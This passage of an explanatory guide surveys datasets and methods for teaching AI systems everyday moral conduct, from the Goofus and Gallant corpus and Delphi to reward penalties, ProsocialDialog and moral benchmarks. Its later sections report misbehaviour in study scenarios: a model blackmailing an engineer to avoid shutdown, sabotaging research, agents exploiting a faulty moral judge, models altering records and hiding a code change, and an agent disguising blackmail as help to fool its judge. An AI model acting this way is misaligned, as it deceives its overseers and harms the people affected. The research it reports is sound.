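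For the human check, reviewers saw the two principles GPT-4o had chosen for a panel and marked either, both or neither as correct. After a trial on 50 panels, the team had people review 100 panels drawn at random from the rest. The reviewers accepted at least one principle in 93% of cases and both in 61%. They had an easier task than the crowd workers, who had to choose from 27 principles, so these figures look much better than a kappa of 0.54. The reviewers only had to say whether a suggestion was reasonable, and several pairs of principles might have passed for the same panel. The check shows that the labels are mostly defensible, but that the second principle is considerably less reliable than a user might assume.

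### The test scores

Al Nahian and colleagues then fine-tuned several models on the corpus, most of them versions of BERT, a language model from 2018.

| Task | What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable or not, full text set | Text | about 94% |
| Same task and texts, sentiment model with no training on the strip | Text | 62% |
| Acceptable or not, smaller set with pictures | Picture only | 70 to 72% |
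| | Text only | 71 to 73% |
| | Picture and text | 77% |
| Naming either of the two principles | Text and the strip's verdict | 75% |
| Naming Principle 1 | Text and the strip's verdict | 52 to 53% |

The full text set had 832 texts for training and 555 for testing. For the smaller set, Al Nahian and colleagues say the test portion had 164 panels, but all the accuracies they report for it match whole numbers of panels out of 155. The 2022 test set had 155 panels, so they may have reused that split. The other scores imply that 91 of the 155 panels had the same label. A program that always gave that label would have scored 59%, only about 11 points below the 70% score.

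Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that combining pictures and text improves performance significantly. But the combined model was right about only six more of the 155 panels than the best text-only model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also report that the model named principles better without the scene description, but the difference was one panel under the strict scoring and none under the lenient scoring.

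The 75% for principles also needs careful interpretation, because it measures agreement with GPT-4o's labels and the model's input included whether the boy had behaved well. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed answers and false alarms and runs from 0 to 1, was only about 0.36. The large gap between the two figures suggests that the model did well on common principles and poorly on rare ones. With 655 training panels and 27 principles, each principle would have been the first label on an average of 24 panels.

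Models reading only text reached 94% on the full set and 73% on the smaller one, which is also puzzling because the full set had just 177 more training examples. Its older texts may have been easier, but they made up only about 41% of the total. If the test set had the same mix, a model that got every older text right would still have needed about 90% on the newer ones to reach 94% overall. Recurring lessons with similar wording might explain part of the gap. A builder should not rely on the 94% until somebody explains the rest.

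A high score can also reflect familiarity with the strip. In 2019, a fine-tuned BERT model matched the strip's verdicts 91% of the time, compared with 82% for people. The model was trained on hundreds of labelled examples and could learn how the magazine writes about each boy, so it is unlikely that it understood manners better than people did. In two tests on other stories, its accuracy fell to 74% and 65%.

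Children can recognise bad behaviour from the strip's pictures alone. In *Is He Being Bad?*, Carter, Williams and colleagues (2012) showed 25 children aged 7 to 16 pairs of pictures and asked in which one the blond boy was being bad. The children did well, though the study excluded four others who had scored below 70%. Choosing between two pictures is also easier than judging a single picture, which the models had to do.

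Newer models still do worse with comics than with text. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five of them on 30 short stories about norms such as queuing and not littering, each presented as text and as a four-panel comic, and all five did better with the text. They had the most trouble with complex norms, such as when a bystander scolds other people for failing to scold a litterer. GPT-4o did best in both formats, but it had written the stories and drawn the comics, which may have helped.

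### What the sentiment model rules out

Lim worried that, with EthicsNet, a model might sort texts by some superficial feature and only appear to understand ethics. Al Nahian and colleagues tested one such feature, emotional tone. They took a model already trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and ran it on the strip's texts. If Gallant's sentences were cheerful and Goofus's were gloomy, this model should have done nearly as well as the fine-tuned ones. It scored 62%, so tone helps predict the verdict but cannot account for a fine-tuned model's 94%.

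Other shortcuts remain possible. Gallant may say "please", "thank you" and "may I" far more often than Goofus, and a model could do well by detecting those phrases. A sentiment model trained on film reviews might not have learned to treat them as positive. The comparison was also uneven, because the fine-tuned models were trained on 832 labelled texts from the strip and the sentiment model on none. In the 2019 paper, BERT scored 61% before fine-tuning, almost the same as the sentiment model, so lack of training on the strip may explain much of the gap.

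A more demanding comparison would be to train a simple program on the same 832 texts using only word counts. If it came close to 94%, vocabulary alone would explain most of the result. A builder could also keep the contrasting panels of each strip together when splitting the data into training and test sets, and give credit only when the model judges both boys correctly.

### The broken camera

Al Nahian and colleagues give an example of a text that is difficult for their model: "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry, says he". They explain that breaking the camera goes against the norm, but apologising for it instead of hiding it is commendable.

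The sentence describes two things the boy did, but the record allows only one label. The speaker is presumably Gallant, in which case the whole sentence counts as acceptable in the corpus. A parent would want more information, including how the camera broke.

| How the camera broke | He tells his father | He hides the camera |
|---|---|---|
| It slipped out of his hands | An accident, honestly admitted | An accident, then concealment |
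| He was playing with it after his father had said no | Disobedience, honestly admitted | Disobedience, then concealment |

A single label works fairly well for three of these cases but fails for the boy who disobeyed and then owned up. Labelling his behaviour "acceptable" would excuse the disobedience, while labelling it "unacceptable" would suggest that he should have kept quiet. A reader can't tell from the original sentence whether he disobeyed.

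Most parents could explain to a five-year-old that he shouldn't have touched the camera but was right to tell. The case involves no dilemma or disputed theory, but it is hard for the dataset because the strip's verdict depends on which boy is shown and applies to everything in his panel. The case also involves a norm that applies only after something has gone wrong. Gallant seldom does anything wrong, so the strip probably has few examples of how a decent person behaves after making a mistake.

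This gap is serious for a machine. A model trained on such data may learn to associate damage with bad conduct. If an assistant deletes the wrong file and that model scores the assistant's possible replies, "I think I deleted your file, and I'm sorry" could score lower than a cheerful message that doesn't mention the file. A builder can reduce the risk by labelling the mistake and the response separately, and by adding pairs of records in which the same mistake is admitted in one and covered up in the other.

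### Limits of the corpus

The corpus records what one American magazine wanted children to learn over 23 years. *Learning Norms from Stories* acknowledges that the strip's values are American. In 2000, Alan Block criticised the strip for hardly ever dealing with real prejudice, which children do meet. The strip appears only once a month, so the dataset can't grow quickly.

Harrison's slides list "Black and White Morality" as a problem, and the principles solve only part of it. They give a reason for each verdict but don't indicate how good or bad the conduct is, so a small lapse in table manners counts the same as a theft. The corpus also has no label for conduct that is good but optional. It is still useful as a set of examples of basic manners, and a parent could check much of it in an afternoon. It is less suitable as a benchmark for recent language models, because their pre-training data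 may have included the strip and they could recognise it even without the names.

The corpus's title gives its purpose as value alignment, which Al Nahian and colleagues define as ensuring that a system pursues only goals beneficial to humans. Their tests measure only moral judgement, since no model had to decide what to do about the television. Researchers have also used a model trained on the strip to reward agents for acceptable behaviour, which comes closer to teaching conduct. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews this approach.

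## Training a system on the examples

A developer can use a dataset to train a judge, a model that reads a description of an action and outputs a moral verdict. The developer can then use the judge to steer an agent, a program that chooses its own actions, away from actions that receive a negative verdict. Alternatively, the developer can train a language model directly on examples of good conduct.

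### Delphi: a model trained to judge

The best-known judge is Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues trained on 1.7 million everyday judgements. They built it in four steps:

1. They started from T5-11B, a pre-trained language model with 11 billion internal numbers, in a version that had already had extra training on common-sense questions.
2. They combined ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories and Scruples with a fifth dataset, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, in which annotators had marked social media posts for offensiveness.
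3. They turned this material into three exercises: give a short verdict in words, answer yes or no, or say which of two actions is morally better.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the exercises.

The trained model accepts almost any short description, including ones that no annotator has seen. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as OK, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. All three descriptions contain the word "killing", so the model must have used the rest of the phrase.

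Delphi gave the correct verdict on 92.8% of unseen examples from the same collection, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from 2020. A verdict counted as correct if crowd workers would agree with it, which does not guarantee that it was right. The comparison favoured Delphi because GPT-3 had not had the same training, so it had less chance to learn how these workers think and phrase their verdicts.

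The team put Delphi online on 14 October 2021. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) recounts that social media users began posting its mistakes almost immediately. The team then changed the website to make clear that Delphi was only a research demonstration, and updated the software to stop it giving racist and sexist verdicts. In their paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge Delphi's "pervasive biases and inconsistencies".

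Some of Delphi's verdicts are not about morality. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) notes that Delphi answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon. The first is medical advice and the second a religious rule. A model trained on both kinds of answer along with moral ones cannot indicate which kind it is giving. A builder can prevent this by having annotators mark items that raise no moral question.

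To find out which principles Delphi had learned, Fraser and colleagues gave it three questionnaires that psychologists use on people. Its answers gave more weight to personal autonomy than to religion or community, and more to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority or purity. It agreed with every statement about valuing everyone's welfare equally and with none that allowed harming someone for a greater good. These answers broadly fit what researchers know about young, English-speaking North Americans, the group that supplied many of the labels.

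Delphi's profile is less reliable than a person's would be. In part of one questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every original statement, so Fraser and colleagues had to look for differences in how consistently it rejected mildly opposed versions of those statements.

### Is an average of opinions a moral judgement?

Talat and colleagues mainly object that averaging opinions does not produce ethics. They compare Delphi with a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Averaging worked there because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. Moral questions have no such measurement, and the average mostly reflects the majority. In some parts of Europe, for example, most people hold hostile views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could reproduce that hostility as the correct answer.

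Talat and colleagues also reject the claim that Delphi is purely descriptive. A dataset can record that people disagree, but a model that answers "It's wrong" about a new case is prescribing something. Nobody is accountable for that prescription, because the crowd workers never saw the case and the model is not an agent that can be held responsible. Talat and colleagues would prefer specific safety measures and tools that assist human decisions, noting that a seat belt protects people without any understanding of ethics.

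Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi on the grounds that it predicts what people would say and does not establish what is right. They present it as the bottom-up half of Rawls's method, which still needs principles of justice to overrule prejudiced opinions. They add that software already makes morally loaded decisions, such as screening job applications, at a speed and scale that regulation and human supervision cannot fully cover. In their view, leaving such systems without moral training also has consequences.

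Talat and colleagues go too far in treating every prediction of a moral judgement as a prescription. A pollster can forecast that 80% of Americans will call something rude without endorsing their view. But Delphi's answers, such as "It's rude", do not look like forecasts, because they don't include a population or a share of votes. Delphi's team could have answered much of the criticism by printing both. The defence that a model only describes opinion fails completely once its judgements control another system, because that system has to follow the predicted opinion as a rule.

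### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Agents often learn by reinforcement learning. The agent tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. If the reward counts only money, the agent will learn to keep wallets. A judge can correct this by imposing a penalty:

r' = r − λp

Here r is the original reward, p is the judge's probability that the action is wrong, and r' is the reward the agent learns from. The builder chooses λ (lambda), which sets how heavily the penalty counts. Suppose keeping the wallet has r = 5 and p = 0.9, and returning it has r = 3 and p = 0.05.

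| λ | Keeping: 5 − 0.9λ | Returning: 3 − 0.05λ | The agent learns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | keep it |
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.95 | keep it |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.85 | return it |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.75 | return it |

Returning wins when 3 − 0.05λ is greater than 5 − 0.9λ. This simplifies to 0.85λ > 2, so λ must exceed about 2.35.

A large λ also magnifies the judge's mistakes, so a very large value isn't necessarily the safest. Suppose the passer-by has to run after the woman to return the wallet, and the judge wrongly classifies this as harassment, with p = 0.6. Walking on without a word earns 0, with p = 0.3. Returning the wallet is now the best choice only if λ is between about 6.7 and 10. The agent keeps the wallet if λ is lower and walks on if it is higher.

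A penalty is also a weak way to teach helpfulness. If returning the wallet earned nothing, the agent would do it only if the judge rated walking on as worse. A judge trained on the everyday part of ETHICS would probably rate the two about the same, because that dataset puts helpful and merely harmless actions in the same class.

### Agents steered by Goofus and Gallant

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used the judge from *Learning Norms from Stories*, which had learned from the Goofus and Gallant strip. They wrote three small text worlds, each with a different conflict between the task and good behaviour:

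- In Playground World, the agent gets ready for a match and can help or interrupt its teammates along the way.
- In Superhero World, it has to stop a bank robbery, and the violent route is shorter than the peaceful one.
- In Clerk World, it stamps forms in a post office, and each time it helps someone it loses the reward for one form.

The judge needed sentences to work on, so crowd workers described every action, and the team kept three descriptions of each. The team then multiplied by the judge's scores instead of subtracting a penalty, and tried three versions:

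| Agent | What the judge changes | Superhero World | Clerk World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Prefers the violent route | Almost never helps |
| GG-pos | Multiplies the reward by the score for "acceptable" | Almost always peaceful | Almost never helps |
| GG-mix | Multiplies the reward by the "acceptable" score minus the "unacceptable" score | Almost always peaceful | Almost never helps |
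| GG-shaped | Multiplies the agent's own preference for each action by that difference | Peaceful more often than not | Helps much more often |

GG-shaped used a method called policy shaping, which leaves the reward unchanged and alters how the agent chooses among actions. It was helpful in Clerk World but earned only about 40% of the highest task score that any agent reached, because every act of help there lowers the score.

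Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the judge's contribution was too small to make up for the lost forms in the other two versions. A simpler explanation, based on the formulas, is that helping a customer brings no task reward, and multiplying zero by the judge's score still gives zero. Multiplication can also cause a problem in GG-shaped. If the agent's preference for an action is −2 and the judge's score is −1, the product is +2, so an action with two negative scores moves up the ranking. A builder who copies the method should check for this or subtract a penalty instead.

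In Playground World, about 40% of the actions of GG-pos and GG-shaped counted as "normative", while the baseline agent learned to skip such actions. This is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the paper defines an action as normative if the task does not require it and it does not make the quest fail. Taken literally, that would include annoying a teammate. The judge also scored annoying and helping teammates almost alike. Averaged over the descriptions, "annoy teammates" scored 0.345 for acceptable and 0.218 for unacceptable, and "help teammates" scored 0.363 and 0.200. The judge also rated avoiding the team meeting above joining it. The Superhero World result is more convincing, because the researchers compared peaceful actions with violent ones.

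### The Jiminy Cricket games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used much larger worlds, from 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading games company of the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every place where a player could do something morally significant. They recorded whether each action was good or bad, whether it affected the player or others, and how serious it was on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder scores 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1.

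In expert players' walkthroughs of the games, 17.2% of rewarded actions were immoral, so an agent trained only on the score would learn that wrongdoing is sometimes rewarded.

The agent uses GPT-2, an older language model, to suggest actions, and learns to estimate how much future reward each will bring. The judge is a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on the everyday part of ETHICS. If the judge's score for an action exceeds a threshold, the program subtracts 10 from the agent's estimate, which in practice bans the action. For comparison, the team also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward after the agent had acted, which is closer to the penalty formula above. They ran both methods again with the students' annotations in place of the judge, to show what a perfect judge would achieve.

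| Method | Immorality per episode | Progress in the game |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Trained judge, lower reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Trained judge, banned actions | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect judge, lower reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Perfect judge, banned actions | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Using the trained judge to ban actions reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, but this doesn't match the averages. The original score is roughly 64% higher than the new one, which is a 39% reduction. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, and two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the total improvement.

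The agents also made very little progress, even though the team started some runs partway through each game. An agent that completes less than 4% of a game encounters few of its opportunities to act immorally. The experts finished every game and scored 14.12 for immorality, partly because some games require wrongdoing.

The difference in results between the trained judge and the perfect one shows how much depends on the judge. The trained judge received only the word "I" followed by the action, as in "I take wallet," so it had no information about whose wallet it was or whether the agent meant to give it back. Lowering the reward has one advantage here, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, because the program can judge an action after its consequences appear.

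*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) later introduced GALAD, an agent for the same games. GALAD also uses language models trained on social norms, and restricts its actions to ones that fit those norms.

### How an agent exploits a faulty judge

An agent in training tries many actions and keeps those that score well. If the judge gives high scores to some bad actions, the agent is likely to find them, even without any intention to deceive.

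Suppose the judge has learned that "keeps" and "takes" signal wrongdoing but gives only p = 0.1 to "looks after the wallet at home". The agent still ends up with the money, so the action earns 5. With λ = 3, looking after the wallet scores 4.7 and returning it scores 2.85. The agent will learn to choose the first action, and the judge will record almost no wrongdoing. Returning the wallet scores higher only if λ exceeds 40, and a penalty that large would distort many other choices.

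Accuracy on a test set gives little protection, because the agent favours actions that earn a high reward rather than picking at random. Suppose a judge misses one bad action in 20, and 50 different bad actions would earn a high reward. If the misses are independent, the chance that the judge misses at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The agent needs only one such action, because it can repeat it.

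Al Nahian and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem. They trained the GG-mix agent in Superhero World three times, using a different set of descriptions for the same actions each time. With two of the sets, the agent strongly preferred good actions. With the third, the judge misjudged some of the descriptions, and the agent learned a mixture of good and bad actions. Because the agent did not choose the wording, this shows that it followed the judge's errors but not that it searched for them.

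A builder can reduce the risk by having people label the actions the agent favours and adding these examples to the judge's training data. The builder should also evaluate the agent with something other than the judge that trained it, such as the Jiminy Cricket annotations. Hendrycks and colleagues meant these annotations only for evaluation, but their reason was to test whether agents could learn to behave well without an unrealistic amount of human feedback.

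In a simple game, the builder can replace the learned judge with a calculation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or betray the other. A player scores higher by betraying, whatever the other does, but both score lower if both betray than if both cooperate. A moral reward could be the two players' combined score, which leaves no wording for the agent to exploit. *MoralReason* (2025) describes work by Tennant and colleagues (2024), who trained language-model agents in such games with separate rewards for utilitarian and duty-based ethics. The agents applied what they had learned to other games, but *MoralReason* questions how much this shows, because the training and test games were so alike.

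*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on the calculated best moves for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one. The method needs no annotators, but it works only where somebody can write the moral preference as a formula, and nobody has one for staring or for owning up to a breakage.

### ProsocialDialog: learning to answer badly behaved people

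A language model can also learn good conduct without a judge. The training program gives the model a conversation and a good reply, and raises the probability of each word in that reply, so the model learns to produce the reply itself.

Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) built *ProsocialDialog*, a training dataset, because chatbots tended to agree with whatever people told them. When a user wrote "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone", GPT-3 and two other models condoned it. Developers had mostly tried to detect such messages and change the subject, which disrupts the conversation and can block harmless discussion of race or gender.

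Kim and colleagues needed conversations in which one speaker behaves badly and the other responds well. No large collection existed, and asking people to write the bad lines could have upset them, so GPT-3 played the badly behaved speaker:

1. The team took problematic situations from Social Chemistry 101, ETHICS and the Social Bias Inference Corpus.
2. GPT-3 turned each situation into an opening remark, a question about it and an answer. Crowd workers later corrected these lines.
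3. A worker chose or wrote one or two rules of thumb that applied, such as "You should look out for others", and wrote a constructive reply based on them.
4. GPT-3 continued the conversation and a worker replied again, up to a total of six turns.
5. Three other workers checked each conversation for incoherent lines and for harsh or accusing replies. The team redid 13.9% of the conversations after the first check and 3.5% after the second.

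The guidance for replies came from research on persuasion and favoured asking a question before objecting, showing empathy and suggesting a better course of action. If a user wrote that he had found a wallet and was keeping the cash, a good reply might ask whether the wallet had a name in it, mention how worried the owner must be, and suggest handing it in.

The dataset has 58,137 conversations with about 331,000 lines. Three annotators rated how cautiously a chatbot should respond at each point, and the team published each annotator's ratings. The highest level, "needs intervention", covers cases that require a person to act, such as medical emergencies.

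Kim and colleagues trained two models on this material: Prost, which writes replies, and Canary, which rates how much caution a conversation needs and produces relevant rules of thumb for another model to use when it replies. The researchers report that Prost's replies were more socially acceptable than those of other leading models of the time, including on conversations from outside the dataset. Canary's rules also led existing models to give significantly more prosocial replies without further training. Because Canary is separate from the chatbot, a builder can update its rules when norms change without changing the chatbot.

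In these conversations, though, the other speaker is always the one who has done something wrong, so the model learns to comment on other people's behaviour but gets no practice in resisting temptation or admitting its own mistakes.

### Do good examples change behaviour broadly?

Nobody can write an example for every situation, so a system must apply what it learns from the examples to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *Teaching Claude Why*, a study at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In their tests, a model works in a fictional organisation and has a goal that it can achieve unethically. In one test, the model learns of an engineer's affair and can blackmail him to stop him shutting it down. The other tests involve sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

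They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour across the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
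| Advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour had surprisingly little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Replies that also explained the ethical reasons worked far better. The most efficient examples were those in which the user faces the temptation and the model only gives advice. They performed as well as the larger set with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

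The team obtained the better replies by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote them, then removed the instructions before training. The most successful instructions were to be open about uncertainty, follow established rules, avoid deception and leave final decisions to people. The replies may therefore have shown more cautious behaviour as well as better reasons, so the experiment does not completely separate the two.

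For the advice examples, the model drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. When the team left out the rewriting, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. Much of the effort in a dataset of this kind should therefore go into revising the replies, even if that means adding fewer new situations.

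Training on scenarios close to the tests can also improve the test score more than the behaviour the test is supposed to measure. This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The stories did not mention blackmail. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations with users, which is the closest any of this evidence comes to everyday manners. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter, and think that any stories about kind and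 ethical AI systems might be enough.

In a related experiment, Anthropic researchers first taught two Qwen models a written specification of good behaviour and then trained them on demonstrations of it. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. An existing method that trains on demonstrations with written-out reasoning reduced it only to 48% and 14%. Training on either the specification or the demonstrations alone was much less effective than combining them.

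In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier, during pre-training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. Few dataset builders can afford to pre-train a model, but those who can may want to include examples of good behaviour from the start.

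These results make it plausible that a modest set of good examples can improve behaviour well beyond the situations it describes, if the replies give reasons and the material is varied. Much of the evidence comes from a developer testing its own methods. Kutasov and colleagues say their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations, and in later simulations of other settings, Anthropic researchers still found models altering records and hiding a code change. The tests also concern blackmail and sabotage, and nobody in these studies checked whether the trained models became more considerate in small matters.

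### Bad examples spread too

Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can worsen its behaviour in general, an effect they call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) credits Betley and colleagues with showing that models trained on insecure computer code, for instance, misbehave in unrelated tasks.

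In the same paper's own experiment, fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the model's score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity towards honesty while it was answering. This more than restored the honesty score but left the rate of misaligned answers above 20%.

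Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task causes broad damage, but affects some questions much more than others. They varied the training schedule, but found no strong case in which a model learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Fine-tuning also changed the model's internal activity on unrelated questions, and these changes partly matched those on the training examples, which may help explain why the effect spreads.

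In datasets of everyday conduct, often half of the actions are bad on purpose, so it matters which lines a model learns to imitate. A model trained to judge actions needs the bad ones to learn the difference, but a model trained to write replies should see them only as context to respond to. Prost was trained this way, with GPT-3's bad lines as context and the workers' replies as the text to imitate. Training on every line of the conversations would also teach the model to write the bad lines, such as those of the person who ignored the overdose.

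## Testing what the system has learned

Most published tests of what a judge or chatbot has learned measure its moral judgement and report a single figure, the share of items on which its verdict matches the label. ETHICS has the longest record of such figures.

### Scores on ETHICS since 2020

ETHICS has five parts: everyday morality, justice, duties, virtues and rankings by pleasantness. When Hendrycks and colleagues released it, models averaged under 50% across the five parts on the harder of its two test sets. GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned, did about as well as fine-tuned models on the harder set but worse than much smaller fine-tuned models on the ordinary set.

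General-purpose chatbots now do well on the everyday part without that training. The table compares them with ALBERT-xxlarge, the strongest model in the original paper.

| Model | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-xxlarge, fine-tuned (2020) | Everyday morality, harder test set | 59% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Short everyday scenarios | 95% or 78% |
| | Long everyday scenarios | 78% or 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Small subset of short everyday scenarios | 94% |
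| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | The same | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | The same | 92% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 400 items from several parts | 67.4% |

The figures for ALBERT and GPT-4 come from *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023). The next three are each model's best result in *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which compares ways of prompting a model. These three models come from rival companies and score within two points of one another. None beats GPT-4's 95%, although the two papers did not use the same items. Newer models may do a little better, but there isn't much room above 94%. Everyday moral judgement of this kind therefore no longer separates the leading models.

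GPT-4 has two scores for each kind of scenario because the testers worded the question in two ways. On the short scenarios, it was right 95% of the time when asked whether the action was ethically acceptable, and 78% when asked whether the author had done the right thing. The second score is probably lower because some actions labelled "not clearly wrong", such as eating a sandwich, are ones few people would call the right thing to do. On the long scenarios, GPT-4 scored 78% when asked about right and wrong, and 60% when asked, in the forum's own language, whether the author was an asshole. These differences of 17 and 18 points are much larger than the gaps between the 2025 models.

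GPT-5's low score comes from *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) and covers more than everyday morality. In the virtue part of that paper's sample, 88.3% of the items had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have beaten all three models in the study. The low score does not mean that GPT-5 has worse moral judgement than GPT-4, because "a score on ETHICS" can refer to very different tasks.

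The same study gave the models 400 items from Moral Stories. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, a Llama model 74.8% and a Qwen model 49.9%, the score expected from guessing. An old benchmark can thus still separate strong models from weak ones when it can no longer rank the strong ones.

### When nearly every model passes

If a model answers 500 items and gets 490 right, it scores 98%. Another 500 items of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The usual 95% margin of error is

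1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02 / 500) ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2 percentage points either way. A rival that scores 97% may be just as good.

Comparing the two models item by item gives a sharper answer, because they probably fail some of the same items. The results might look like this:

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 481 | 9 |
| Model wrong | 4 | 6 |

Only the 13 items on which the models differ can show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of those items would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would occur about 27% of the time. So even the paired comparison gives no good reason to prefer the model that scored 98%. If the models were tested on separate samples of items, each sample would need about 1,900 items just to bring the margin of error on a one-point difference down to one point.

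Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. GPT-5 disagreed with the label on only five of its 400 Moral Stories items. That dataset includes the story in which fetching a curry is labelled immoral, and a model that judges it acceptable is marked wrong. When scores are already this high, a further increase may mean only that a model has learned the annotators' mistakes.

A saturated benchmark is still useful for detecting regressions. If a model scores 98% and its next version scores 85%, something has gone wrong, and the builder can look for the cause before releasing the new version.

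### Items the model has already seen

ETHICS and Moral Stories have been public since 2020, so a model's pre-training data may include the test items and their labels. A model that has memorised the answers to half of a test and gets 84% of the rest right will score 92%, which overstates its ability on new cases by eight points. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* calls GPT-4's results impressive on the assumption that the model had not trained on the dataset, which outsiders cannot easily check.

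The best-known fables appear all over the internet with their morals attached, so a model can often identify the moral from memory. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) is a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the moral of a fable or short story from several tempting options. It also includes altered versions designed to expose models that rely on memory or other shortcuts. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but the alterations still misled them. The best models also rejected their own earlier answers in roughly 20% of cases, depending on how the question framed the choice. For example, a model might choose "slow and steady wins the race" from a list, then answer "no" when asked directly whether that is the moral.

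The contradictions show that the answers were unstable, but memory may not have been the cause, since an unfamiliar way of asking could have the same effect. Finding the moral of a fable is also closer to reading comprehension than to judging what somebody should do. The technique still transfers well to other benchmarks. A builder can write new items, keep them off the internet, and compare the model's score on them with its score on the public ones. A large drop suggests that the public score came partly from memory.

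### Small edits that change the answer

A contrast set tests whether a model uses the facts that decide a case. The builder edits a few words of an item so that the right answer changes, then checks whether the model's verdict changes too. In the wallet record, "She walks on without noticing" could become "She tells him he can have it", which makes keeping the wallet acceptable.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, wrote variations on the first 333 rows of Moral Stories and used them to test a classifier trained on that dataset.

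| What changed | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 99.8% |
| The norm, replaced by a misleading one | Same | 98.8% |
| The wording, made to sound good or bad | Same | 77% |
| A fact about the situation, often in three to five words | Reversed | 51% |

He also swapped the characters' genders and gave them names from ethnic minorities, which made almost no difference.

A classifier that ignored the edits would have kept all its old answers and scored close to zero. This one scored 51% because it reversed its verdict in about half the cases. The edits therefore affected it, but it was no better than chance at getting the new answer right.

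Misleading norms did surprisingly little damage, given that supplying the norm had clearly helped the model that Emelin and colleagues tested. The classifier probably also had access to each story's telltale ending, in which case it would have had little need for the norm.

For the loaded wording, Fitzgerald tried to describe the same event in a way that suggested a verdict. "Throwing away children's clothes" could become "throwing away clothes that could have gone to impoverished children". He concedes that some of these changes might also change a person's verdict, so not all of the lost 23 points are errors. He also warns that if a judge relies on wording, an agent that describes its own actions could report blackmailing a politician as helping him to reconsider his policies, and the judge might approve.

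Fitzgerald worked alone, so only he judged which edits reversed the right answer. He also tested an older type of classifier, so his figures are weak evidence about current chatbots. But anyone can apply his method to a current model, and a few dozen edited items would be enough to reveal a weakness this large.

### Details that should make no difference

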